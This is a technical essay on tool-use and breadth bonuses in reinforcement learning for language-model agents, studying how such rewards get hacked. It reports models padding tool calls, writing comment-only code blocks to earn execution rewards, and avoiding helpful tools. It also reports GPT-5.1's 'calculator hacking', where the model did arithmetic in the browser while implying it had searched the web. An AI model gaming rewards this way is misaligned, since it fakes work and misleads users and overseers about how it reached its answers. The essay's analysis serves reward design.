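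Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, riding in a circle earns nothing, because the bicycle returns to the potential it started with. Ng and colleagues prove that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal. Any other form might change them, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

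A breadth bonus might seem to fit this form. Let the potential be $\beta$ times the number of distinct tools used so far, with no discounting. The first call to each tool then earns $\beta$, and repeated calls earn nothing. Over an episode of $N$ steps, all the potentials except the last and the first cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0) = \beta K$$

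This is the ordinary breadth bonus, which makes padding optimal in the example. The proof doesn't cover it, because the final potential depends on what the agent did. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe Grześ's remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. The last step then cancels all the bonus the agent has collected. The padded run gains 0.8 along the way and loses it at the end, so it is worth 0.62 again, compared with 0.76 for the honest run.

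The same argument works with discounting. When the final potential is zero, the discounted shaping rewards always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every episode starts with no tools used, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, whether the policy is broad or narrow. A bonus with this guarantee cannot favor breadth at the optimum, even to break a tie between a broad policy and a narrow one that are equally good at the task.

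The shaping could still help an agent discover useful tools during training. Forbes and colleagues extend the guarantee to bonuses that depend on the agent's history but not on its future actions. In two small grid worlds, their method prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up learning. But this benefit requires an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps. Basic GRPO with one reward at the end uses only the total reward. The bonuses and the final deduction cancel in that total, so the shaping would have no effect.

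Another option is to reduce the bonus to zero over the course of training, as a method called PIES does with shaping rewards. Forbes and colleagues note that this preserves the optimum only by removing the extra reward for part of the training. With GRPO, even a gradual reduction would have an abrupt effect on groups where every rollout is correct. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the padded rollouts in those groups keep their full advantage until the bonus no longer exceeds the penalty for the extra calls.

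Some designers do want the bonus to change which policy is optimal, because they expect breadth to help on new tasks. They then have to decide how much to reward the number of skills an agent uses, without being able to measure the benefit they hope for.

### Paying for one task at the expense of another

Economists have studied this decision for employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills that the tests measured.

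Let activity 1 be measurable and activity 2 not. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount $\alpha_1$ per unit of measured performance. The best rate is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each activity is worth to the employer. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each activity becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how much more burdensome one activity becomes as the worker does more of the other. $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement.

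A computer can count distinct tools without error, so $\sigma_1^2$ is zero and the rate becomes $B_1 - B_2 C_{12}/C_{22}$. This is the value of the counted activity minus the value of the uncounted work it displaces, so the best bonus can be zero or negative even with perfect measurement. If the two activities support each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result for a home improvement contractor. The customer can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, which is essential. They assume that the contractor will do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the customer asks. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put no effort into detail, which would make the job worthless. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage.

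The research assistant faces a similar choice if it can make only eight calls on a hard question. If it uses all of them for careful web searches, it answers correctly 70% of the time, but if it calls each of eight tools once, its success rate is 30%. With a bonus of 0.1 per distinct tool and a penalty of 0.02 per call, the average reward is 0.64 for the careful run and 0.94 for the varied one. The varied run gets the higher reward whenever the bonus is above about 0.057, whatever the call penalty, because both runs make eight calls. Success gating does help here. It reduces the rewards to 0.61 for the careful run and 0.38 for the varied one, because the varied run answers correctly too rarely.

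The comparison with employees has limits. A contractor on a fixed wage still does some work, but a reinforcement learning agent with a constant reward learns nothing, although a language model keeps the habits it had before. The designer of the research assistant can also measure correctness and reward it directly, whereas the customer can't measure the contractor's attention to detail. But the designer still doesn't measure whether each call helped or whether the agent is learning methods that will work on new tasks. Finally, the economic argument depends on the activities competing for effort. With a generous call limit, an agent can do all the useful work and add the padding afterwards. $C_{12}$ is then close to zero, and the best bonus equals the value of one more distinct tool, which is zero if the call is useless.

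Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the ones they want. For an agent, this could mean capping the number of tool calls or providing only the tools relevant to each question. Neither requires the designer to decide how much to reward variety.

### When two rewards count as hackable

Padding is one way in which a training reward can rank two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a general definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the proxy used for training. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

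$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If the research assistant's true reward is correctness minus a penalty for calls, the honest run scores 0.76 and the padded run 0.62. With the breadth bonus, the honest run scores 0.96 and the padded run 1.42. The bonus reverses their ranking, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy reward of 1 per room never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy gives a higher reward for the two rooms. A count of distinct tools has the same weakness. If web search is worth more to an answer than the translator and the citation finder together, an equal bonus for each tool will still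 give a higher reward for using those two than for using web search alone.

Their main theorem applies when the set of policies allows small adjustments to every action probability in every direction. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless exactly the same changes in these frequencies raise both returns, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

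The theorem implies that making the bonus smaller doesn't make it unhackable. A bonus of 0.015, for example, was too small to make an added useless call worthwhile. But suppose one policy makes three calls to two tools and is correct 80% of the time, while another makes three calls to three tools and is correct 79% of the time. The first policy's success rate is higher by 0.01, but the second earns 0.005 more reward. A smaller bonus reduces how much success an agent would give up this way, which may be all a designer needs.

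Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding an exception. If the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, every proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless it treats them all as equal. A designer choosing among a few finished agents is therefore in a better position than one training an agent. But the result guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and a count of tools may not be one.

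The definition is also strict, because two rewards count as hackable even if the policies they rank in opposite orders differ only slightly, or if training would never reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also assume a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so the definition covers a breadth bonus only if the state includes the skills already used. And if the designer wants good performance on unseen tasks, the training environment may have no true reward to compare the bonus with.

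Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the possible policies or limiting how far training optimises the proxy. A designer using a breadth bonus could limit optimisation by stopping training once accuracy stops rising while the number of tools per answer still increases.

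## What agents did when paid for tool use or tool variety

Calculations can show that padding would increase an agent's reward, but not whether the agent will learn to pad. Training may end before it does, or it may find other ways to raise its score. There is little direct evidence about breadth bonuses because most researchers who reward tool use reward any call at all, with ParaManager the clearest exception.

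### ParaManager's reward for three tools

ParaManager works in rounds, and in each round it can make up to four calls in parallel. Yuan and colleagues give each rollout the sum of four rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{div}} + R_{\text{eff}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of rounds in which the model followed the required format. The diversity reward is

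$$R_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\bar{n} \ge 1.25] + \mathbb{1}[U \ge 3]\Big)$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of calls per round, $U$ is the number of distinct tools, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Reaching three tools therefore adds 0.5, half as much as a correct answer. A fourth tool adds nothing.

The efficiency reward $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the average of a length score and a cost score. Each score is 1 up to a target, then falls linearly to 0 at twice the target. The targets are 12,288 tokens for length and eight units for cost. Each call to most tools adds one cost unit, and each call to the tool that pools several solutions adds four, but calls to the Python interpreter and the search engine add none.

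The diversity rewards don't depend on whether the answer is correct. An agent can earn 3 for a wrong answer that meets both diversity conditions, which is also the most it can earn for a correct answer that uses two tools one at a time.

Before training, the code-writing tool dominated the model's calls. Afterwards it accounted for about a quarter, and three other tools for roughly a fifth each. But the bonus may not have caused this change. The "before" figures describe the base model, which Yuan and colleagues trained to imitate worked examples before training it with rewards. They chose a set of examples in which no single tool dominated, so the model may already have been using a wider mix of tools when training with the bonus began.

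ParaManager also chooses which of three language models should carry out many of its calls. After training, it split these calls almost equally among the three (34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%). Yuan and colleagues see this as a sign that it exploits the models' different strengths, but choosing a model at random would also produce a roughly equal split.

The comparison with and without the diversity reward is better evidence, although Yuan and colleagues present it only as training curves. The model used fewer unique tools without the reward, but this shows only that it responded to an incentive. The higher accuracy with the reward may have come from the parallel calls rather than the three tools. In a separate test, a version of ParaManager limited to one call at a time averaged 76.5% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 82.3% for the full version.

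A model can also score well on these problems by repeating the same method. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models that ParaManager calls, averaged 78.0% without any tools when it answered each question eight times and took a majority vote. A high score is therefore weak evidence that varied tools help, though this result doesn't show that they are useless.

### Whether ParaManager needed its third tool

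Yuan and colleagues say that the diversity reward "does not induce redundant tool stacking", which they attribute to the efficiency reward. The formulas discourage long chains of unnecessary calls, partly because tools after the third add no reward. But they do little to discourage an agent from making one or two unnecessary calls to reach three tools.

If ParaManager can solve a problem with the general reasoner alone, it could still raise its diversity reward from 0 to 1 by also calling the Python interpreter and the search engine in the same round, for a total of three calls to three tools. The two extra calls add no units, so the run would total two, one for the reasoner and one for ending the episode, well below the target of eight. The extra calls would lower the efficiency reward only if their text took the run past 12,288 tokens.

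The bonus makes a third tool worth using even after the budget has run out. The third tool adds 0.5 to the total reward, while each unit above the target subtracts 1/16, or 0.0625. A call that uses one unit therefore adds eight times as much reward as it subtracts.

The cost and length scores fell early in training and later recovered. Yuan and colleagues take the recovery to mean that the model learned to make fewer unnecessary calls. The scores measure whether runs became cheaper and shorter, which they did, but not which calls the model dropped.

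In an experiment with different cost targets, lowering the target from eight units to four reduced average maths accuracy from 82.3% to 79.2%, which is indirect evidence that the lower target removed some useful calls. Raising it from eight to 16 increased accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points and used 13% more tokens. These are averages over all the calls, so they can't show whether the model needed a third kind of tool.

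Two example runs show why this is hard to judge. In one, the problem reduces to writing 2024 in binary. ParaManager calls the code-writing tool and the tool that pools solutions, and both return 55. It then calls the code-writing tool again and the reviewer, and both confirm 55. The reviewer is the third distinct tool, so without it the run would have received 0.5 less reward. Counting the call that ends the episode, the run uses exactly eight units, the most it can use without a penalty.

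In the other run, the code gives 21 and the pooled solutions give 45. ParaManager itself identifies the error, which is that the code wrongly excluded leading zeros. It then calls the reviewer, which confirms the error, and the evidence searcher, which confirms a standard counting formula. This run also uses exactly eight units.

A check that only confirms an answer may still be worthwhile, because its result is unknown until it runs. ParaManager's instructions also encourage checking one tool's work with another. But an agent that added unneeded calls to reach three tools could produce the same record as the binary example. Distinguishing useful checks from padding would require removing calls and measuring how often the answers got worse, and Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

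The reinforcement learning stage was also short, at 50 steps with a batch size of 16, which would cover about 800 of the 3,742 training questions. Even if ParaManager did not pad its calls, the same reward might produce padding in a longer run.

### Driving tool use to 100%

*Diversity Over Frequency* tests a simpler incentive. Its main experiments use Mini-o3, a model with about seven billion parameters that can zoom in on part of an image. The training questions are about how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space, such as which of two things a person is facing. At the start of training, the model used its zoom tool in about 20% of rollouts.

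A rollout received the tool-use bonus only if the answer was correct and the model had zoomed in at least once. The table compares the results with those of other training methods.

| Training method | Rollouts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Correctness and a tool-use bonus | 100% | 59.9% |
| Correctness only, with the tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
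| Correctness and an entropy term | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Correctness and an entropy term, with the tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Without a bonus, the model nearly stopped zooming in but still became more accurate. With the bonus, it zoomed in every time, for a gain of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. That gain is uncertain because another model determined which option each response had chosen. People who checked samples disagreed with 6.25% of these decisions for the model trained with the bonus and 2.3% for the model trained only on correctness.

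A more selective bonus applied only to questions where the model rarely zoomed in, and it penalised rollouts with too many calls. Tool use still approached 100% within the first 20 training steps, and accuracy improved only slightly. Training with the main tool-use bonus lowered accuracy on CV-Bench-3D, a separate benchmark of depth perception, from 77.6% to 74.5%, while training on correctness alone lowered it to 76.7%.

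One of the study's two diversity measures is the share of distinct short word sequences in the reasoning text that precedes a zoom. This share fell during training both with and without the bonus.

For images, the paper samples 50 rollouts per question and measures how much the selected regions overlap, using intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover). Lower overlap means more varied regions. The model trained with the bonus selected about three times as many regions per question, but they were about as varied as those selected without it, with an average overlap of 0.557 compared with 0.554.

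The entropy term worked better. It rewards the model for choosing words less predictably, but only when its predictability rises above a set level. Average overlap fell to 0.494 and accuracy rose to 62.9%, although the model had almost stopped zooming in by the end. Using the term for only the first 60 steps gave 62.5% accuracy, so most of the benefit came from early exploration. The term didn't help when the tool was banned, which suggests that exploring with the tool gave the model a benefit that lasted after it stopped using the tool.

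Neither measure counts distinct tools, and the main experiments had only one tool. In that case, a bonus of 0.1 per distinct tool is the same as a bonus of 0.1 for using any tool, so the results apply to a breadth bonus only in this simple case. A follow-up experiment on medical images gave a different model several tools, including text recognition, object detection and segmentation (outlining objects). Accuracy was 46.3% without a bonus, 47.2% with a tool-use bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term. But this experiment measured only how often the model used at least one tool, not how many different tools it used.

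### Code that does nothing

A model can also earn a tool-use bonus without running any operation. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing Python code. When they rewarded every successful execution, the model sometimes wrote code blocks that contained only comments. These blocks had no instructions that could fail, so they earned the bonus. Hong and colleagues had the same problem with their model.

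Song and colleagues print a training log in which the model has reached its turn limit and the system has told it not to use any more tools. The model gives the correct answer, 5, and then adds a code block whose only line is a comment saying that no code is needed. The log records a tool success rate of 100%, although the code came after the answer and so could not have contributed to it.

Rewarding successful calls also made the model worse on average. Across seven benchmarks, the model averaged 66.8% accuracy and 1.42 turns per question when rewarded for correctness and format. Adding a reward for successful calls lowered accuracy to 65.6% and raised the number of turns to 2.26. The change was largest on a counting benchmark, where accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.1% and the number of turns nearly doubled. But accuracy improved on some tests that involve finding small details in large images,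 where cropping is more likely to help.

Song and colleagues' remedy makes the reward depend on how hard the question is for the model. If $\mu$ is the share of correct answers in a group of rollouts, the new reward for tool use is

$$R_{\text{seq}} = w\,d\,\frac{N_{\text{succ}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(0.5-\mu)}} - 0.2$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, $N_{\text{succ}}$ is the number of calls that ran successfully, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of calls. Because the formula uses the share of successful calls, an agent earns no more for ten successful calls than for one.

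The factor $d$ is about 0.68 when every answer in the group is wrong, 0.30 when half are correct and −0.08 when all are correct. In a group of eight, it becomes negative once seven answers are correct. The model then loses reward by calling a tool on a question it can already answer. The loss is small, but when every answer is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn it into a strong signal against calling tools.

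Song and colleagues also trained a version without the 0.2 that makes $d$ negative on easy questions. A successful call then earned about 0.12 when every answer was correct. Tool use kept rising during training, with little gain in accuracy. GRPO amplifying small bonuses on easy questions would explain this result, but the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

The full remedy raised average accuracy to 68.1%, but not all of the gain came from the difficulty adjustment. The remedy also penalizes code that fails to run, and without that penalty, accuracy was 67.5%.

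But the formula doesn't check what the code does. If two of eight answers are correct, a correct rollout with a comment-only block receives about 0.53 for tool use, and a wrong one receives about 0.27. If all eight are wrong, a comment-only block still receives 0.34. The penalty for failed code doesn't apply, because a comment runs without error. The remedy discourages empty calls on easy questions but leaves a substantial reward for them on hard ones. Song and colleagues don't report how often the model wrote empty code under either reward, so it isn't clear whether it exploited the remaining reward.

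### A model that stopped calling tools

A reward can also teach an agent to avoid tools that would help it. In *S1-VL* (2026), the developer ScienceOne AI describes a model for scientific questions that can write code to crop, enlarge or annotate images. Its original reward was

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

The first term rewards a correct answer. The second, $r_{\text{con}}$, depends on whether the reasoning supports the answer and, if the model cropped the image, whether the last crop shows enough to answer the question. Another model judges both. The third term was meant to prevent excessive tool use. It gave the full reward for zero or one tool calls and less for two or more.

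The model learned never to call a tool. Answering without one earned it full marks for efficiency and avoided the check on its crop. A tool call could raise the reward only by improving the answer or the reasoning, and early in training the model was more reliable without calls.

The developers then changed the formula to

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{tool}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

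The new bonus is 1 if the model makes at least one call. The efficiency score is now 0 for no calls and 1 for one call, then falls gradually to 0 at eight calls. The first call therefore adds 0.2 to the reward before the judge evaluates the crop.

The table shows the reward for a correct answer with sound reasoning, assuming that $r_{\text{con}}$ depends only on the reasoning when there is no crop and is otherwise the average of the two judgements.

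| Tool use | Original formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call with a useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call with a useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The revised formula still rewards useless tool calls. A useless crop earns 0.05 more than answering directly, even if the judge correctly gives it no marks. The model could earn more by cropping almost the whole image, because the crop would contain everything needed to answer the question. A code block that produced no image might also earn the full reward if the judge assessed only the reasoning.

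According to *S1-VL*, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, but the published formula doesn't include this condition. If training followed that formula, the model would receive a reward of 0.2 for a single tool call even when its answer was wrong.

*S1-VL* cites more stable reward curves during training as evidence that the problem was solved. These curves are consistent with the model no longer avoiding tools, but a model that made one perfunctory tool call per question could also produce a stable, high reward. The benchmark results are more encouraging. The final training stage, which used the revised reward, raised accuracy on one set of high-resolution images from 86.4% to 91.4%. The model probably learned to make some useful crops, but *S1-VL* doesn't report how many of the model's tool calls were useful.

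Another experiment in *S1-VL* suggests that learning to make unnecessary tool calls can make an agent less accurate, in addition to using more computation. The developers removed image operations from worked examples where they added little, but kept the written reasoning. When they trained a model without removing these operations, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 51.4% on a medical benchmark and from 42.5% to 34.7% on a galaxy classification test. This training stage used imitation rather than rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how a bonus leads to unnecessary calls.

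### GPT-5.1's browser calculator

The cases so far come from research experiments, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed a related fault after release. It used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking".

The available account of the cause comes second-hand from Jayjader, a forum commenter who quoted a passage that appears to come from OpenAI. The passage attributes the behaviour to a training bug that unintentionally rewarded superficial use of web tools. A calculation sent to the browser earned credit as web use, even though the model had looked nothing up. According to the passage, this behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in deployment, but that share doesn't show how often users encountered deception.

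In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI classify calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking that was new in GPT-5.1. They found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, or about one in 2,800. They had predicted a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000 by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from earlier conversations. The gap was their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4, and they attribute it mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one.

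Williams and colleagues measured the rate on only part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Another model labelled the responses. The rate is a share of all responses, including those that didn't need a browser, so it must have been higher among responses that used one.

The behaviour was therefore still present in GPT-5.4, but a single rate can't show whether it was becoming more or less common, or why it persisted. The faulty reward might have remained in use, or later models might have learned the behaviour from earlier models or their data.

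Calculator hacking differs from empty code in that the browser may return a correct result that the model needs to answer the question. Removing the call as a test could therefore make the answer worse, which would suggest that the call had contributed. The problem is that the model gets credit for searching when it has only calculated, and then misleads the user about where its answer came from.

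### Four kinds of failure

These cases fall into four types. The first two columns of the table describe the failure, and the third gives the evidence for it.

| Type | What the agent does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty call | Makes a call that performs no operation | Comment-only code in the models trained by Song and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues |
| Wrong tool | Uses one tool for another tool's work | GPT-5.1's arithmetic in the browser |
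| Ignored output | Makes a real call but doesn't use the result | Possible in ParaManager and in *Diversity Over Frequency*, but not shown in either |
| Call avoidance | Stops calling tools that would help | The original reward in *S1-VL* |

Only ParaManager received a reward for using several different tools, and its results don't show whether it made unnecessary calls to earn it. The other cases are evidence about breadth bonuses only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some types than for others.

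Empty calls are the exploit that applies most directly to the research assistant. Its bonus of 0.1 per distinct tool depends on the names of the tools it calls, just as a tool-use bonus depends on whether it calls one, so an empty Python block would count as using Python. That would earn only one bonus, however, and the assistant would need an equally easy call for each of its other tools. This is harder with tools that reject calls without a valid query or file. A designer can also exclude calls that fail or return nothing, but ParaManager's definition of distinct tools doesn't include such a condition.

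Those restrictions would push the assistant towards calls that run properly but don't affect the answer, such as translating the word "export" or opening a random PDF. Ignored output is therefore probably the main risk with a breadth bonus. It is harder to detect than an empty code block, because the record of calls shows that the translator returned a word but not whether the assistant needed it.

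A breadth bonus could also encourage the assistant to use the wrong tool. Once it has used the calculator, it earns no bonus for using it again, but it can earn another 0.1 by sending the next sum to Python. This is harmless if Python gives the right result, but web search would earn the same 0.1 with more risk of a wrong figure. GPT-5.1 learned to do sums in the browser because it was rewarded for web use. This shows that models can learn such substitutions, but not how often a reward for variety would produce them.

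Call avoidance matters mainly because measures against padding can cause it. A higher penalty per call, or a strict check on each result, makes it safer for the agent to answer without tools. *S1-VL*'s original reward didn't penalise the first call, but the extra check was enough to make the model avoid tools. The same could happen if a designer rewarded the research assistant only for calls that passed a usefulness test and penalised the rest. Early in training, when most of its calls are clumsy, the assistant might stop calling tools before it had learned to use them well.

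## Paying only for skills that contribute to the result

Rewarding the research assistant only for tools that helped to produce the answer would remove its incentive to make unnecessary calls, but the designer would have to identify those tools. Checks that take little compute, such as whether the answer was correct, miss many useless calls. More reliable checks take more compute because they need a second model or extra runs of the task.

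Researchers have tried several such checks on agents that use tools or skill libraries. None of the experiments below rewarded agents for the number of distinct skills they used. They show how well each check separates useful behaviour from useless behaviour, and the effect on a breadth bonus has to be calculated.

### Rewarding skills that a later task reuses

Success gating, which rewards skill use only when the final answer is correct, is the weakest check because answers padded with unnecessary skills are usually correct too. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, it did not stop the model from zooming in on every image.

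Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, ask for success on a second task as well. Their method, SAGE, trains an agent on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that the agent operates by writing Python code. The agent can wrap several steps in a function, which enters its skill library if it runs without an error. In training, the agent attempts two similar tasks in a row, and the second can use functions written during the first. Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, each between 0 and 1, and let $u$ be 1 if the second task uses a function from the first and 0 otherwise. The rewards become

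$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbb{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbb{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbb{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u$$

The agent gets no bonus for a function it never uses again. The bonus also does not grow with the number of functions reused, so the agent has no reason to fill its library with near-copies.

The table gives results on AppWorld's standard test set, where each scenario consists of three similar tasks. Each result is an average over three test runs of the same trained model, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

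| Version | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE's reward | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Reward for task outcomes only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 |
| SAGE's reward, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |

The last row shows how much the library as a whole contributes. Without the library, the agent solved almost as many tasks but needed about a third more steps and completed fewer whole scenarios. The functions therefore mainly saved work and made the agent more consistent. Before training, the model solved 34.7% of tasks with an empty library but only 30.7% with its own functions available, so the skills were a handicap until it learned to use them.

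SAGE's bonus still doesn't depend on whether the second task needed the function. One of the functions that Wang and colleagues print only looks up a password and logs in to Spotify, which takes a few lines of code anyway. An agent that solves both tasks and reuses such a function gets a total reward of 4 instead of 2, the same as if the function had made the second task possible. SAGE doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO doesn't inflate the bonus, but the bonus is already as large as the reward for solving a task.

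The method also needs groups of similar tasks, and a rollout takes about twice as long because the second task has to wait for the first. With three tasks per chain, the share of fully solved scenarios fell to 54.8% and the agent generated 75% more tokens per task, although a longer chain might be expected to give better evidence that a function is useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the first task collects most of the reward for writing functions, while later tasks mostly collect the reward for using them. They also suggest that the libraries within a group of rollouts diverge, which makes the rollouts harder to compare.

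### Charging for calls in proportion to what they achieve

Instead of charging a fixed penalty per call, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, make the cost of a call depend on how much of the task the agent has solved. Each of their training questions comes with a list of $n$ sub-tasks whose answers are known. If the agent makes $c$ calls and solves $m$ sub-tasks, its recall is $m/n$ and its precision is $m/c$. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, known as the F1 score. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it simplifies to

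$$R = \frac{2m}{n + c}$$

Suppose the electricity question has three sub-tasks: finding the first figure, finding the second, and calculating the growth. The honest run solves them with three calls and gets a reward of 1. Adding one useless call lowers the reward to 0.86, and the padded run, with nine calls, gets 0.5.

Under this formula, another call raises the expected reward only if its chance of solving a further sub-task is greater than half the current reward. An agent that has solved nothing yet can make any call without lowering its reward. Once it has solved two of the three sub-tasks in two calls, its reward is 0.8, and the next call needs a better than 40% chance of solving the third. A call that only checks an earlier result always lowers the reward, even if checking is wise.

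Tian and colleagues also trained agents on each half of the score alone. With recall only, extra calls carry no penalty. The number of turns per episode rose sharply, the texts grew longer and training collapsed. With precision only, an agent can get the full score by solving one easy sub-task with one call and then stopping. The number of turns dropped sharply, and this run collapsed later in training. With the combined score, both the number of turns and the training remained stable. The evidence consists of training curves, but they show the two failures a designer has to balance, over-calling and call avoidance.

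An agent can still game a breadth bonus when it is added to the F1 score. If the research assistant also earns 0.1 per distinct tool, the honest run is worth 1.2. Adding one useless tool lowers this to about 1.16 and adding two lowers it to 1.15, but adding all six raises it to 1.3. This happens because each extra call lowers the F1 score by less than the one before, while the bonus per tool stays the same. An agent that tried one extra tool at a time would learn not to pad, but one that tried all eight tools in a run would learn to pad. To prevent this, the bonus per tool would have to be below about 0.083.

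*ASTRA* also helps against padding by training the agent with irrelevant tools alongside the ones it needs, some very similar to the right tool and others quite different. Agents trained with this mix did best, followed by those given randomly chosen extra tools, and then those given only the necessary ones. Tian and colleagues argue that an agent has to encounter plausible but wrong tools to learn to reject them. A breadth bonus would undermine this learning by rewarding the agent for calling those tools.

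With the full method, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use from 52.1% to 64.3%. This gain reflects the whole training stage, including the new environments, so it is weak evidence of the reward's own effect.

Preparing the questions takes the most work. A language model splits each one into sub-tasks and writes a Python tool for most of them, and a program then checks that each tool returns the expected answer. The method suits synthetic questions better than real ones. With a real question, the research assistant might find a page that gives the percentage growth directly and answer in one call, without solving any of the listed sub-tasks. The published formula also has no term for the final answer, so an agent could apparently collect every intermediate result, combine them wrongly and still earn full marks.

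### Asking another model whether a call was necessary

A language model can judge calls without a list of sub-tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, have GPT-5 Nano label each call as necessary or unnecessary, and they subtract 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one:

$$R = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,N_{\text{unnecessary}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent gets no extra reward for necessary calls, so it has no incentive to make more of them.

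Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that a model can learn to make useless tool calls without a bonus for using tools. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. They added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag resembling a web index label, and the model learned to associate the tag with searching. When they put the tag on primary-school maths problems, the model's rate of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. The reward for correct answers had taught it to do this, because an unnecessary search rarely makes an answer wrong.

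The model formed the habit only with the tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on maths. In other runs, the researchers attached cues associated with Python to the maths problems, but these cues produced hardly any needless Python calls. An agent may therefore be most likely to overuse the tools it uses best.

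With the judge's penalty, the rate of search calls on the tagged primary-school problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On harder maths problems, the search rate fell from 22.6% to zero, and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.2%. Two other cues gave similar results. Each condition had only one 30-step training run, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues report the effect of the penalty only on maths problems, where web search is never needed. A model that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on these problems, so the results don't rule out call avoidance. To rule it out, we would need to know how often the penalised model still searched on factual questions, and how accurate its answers were.

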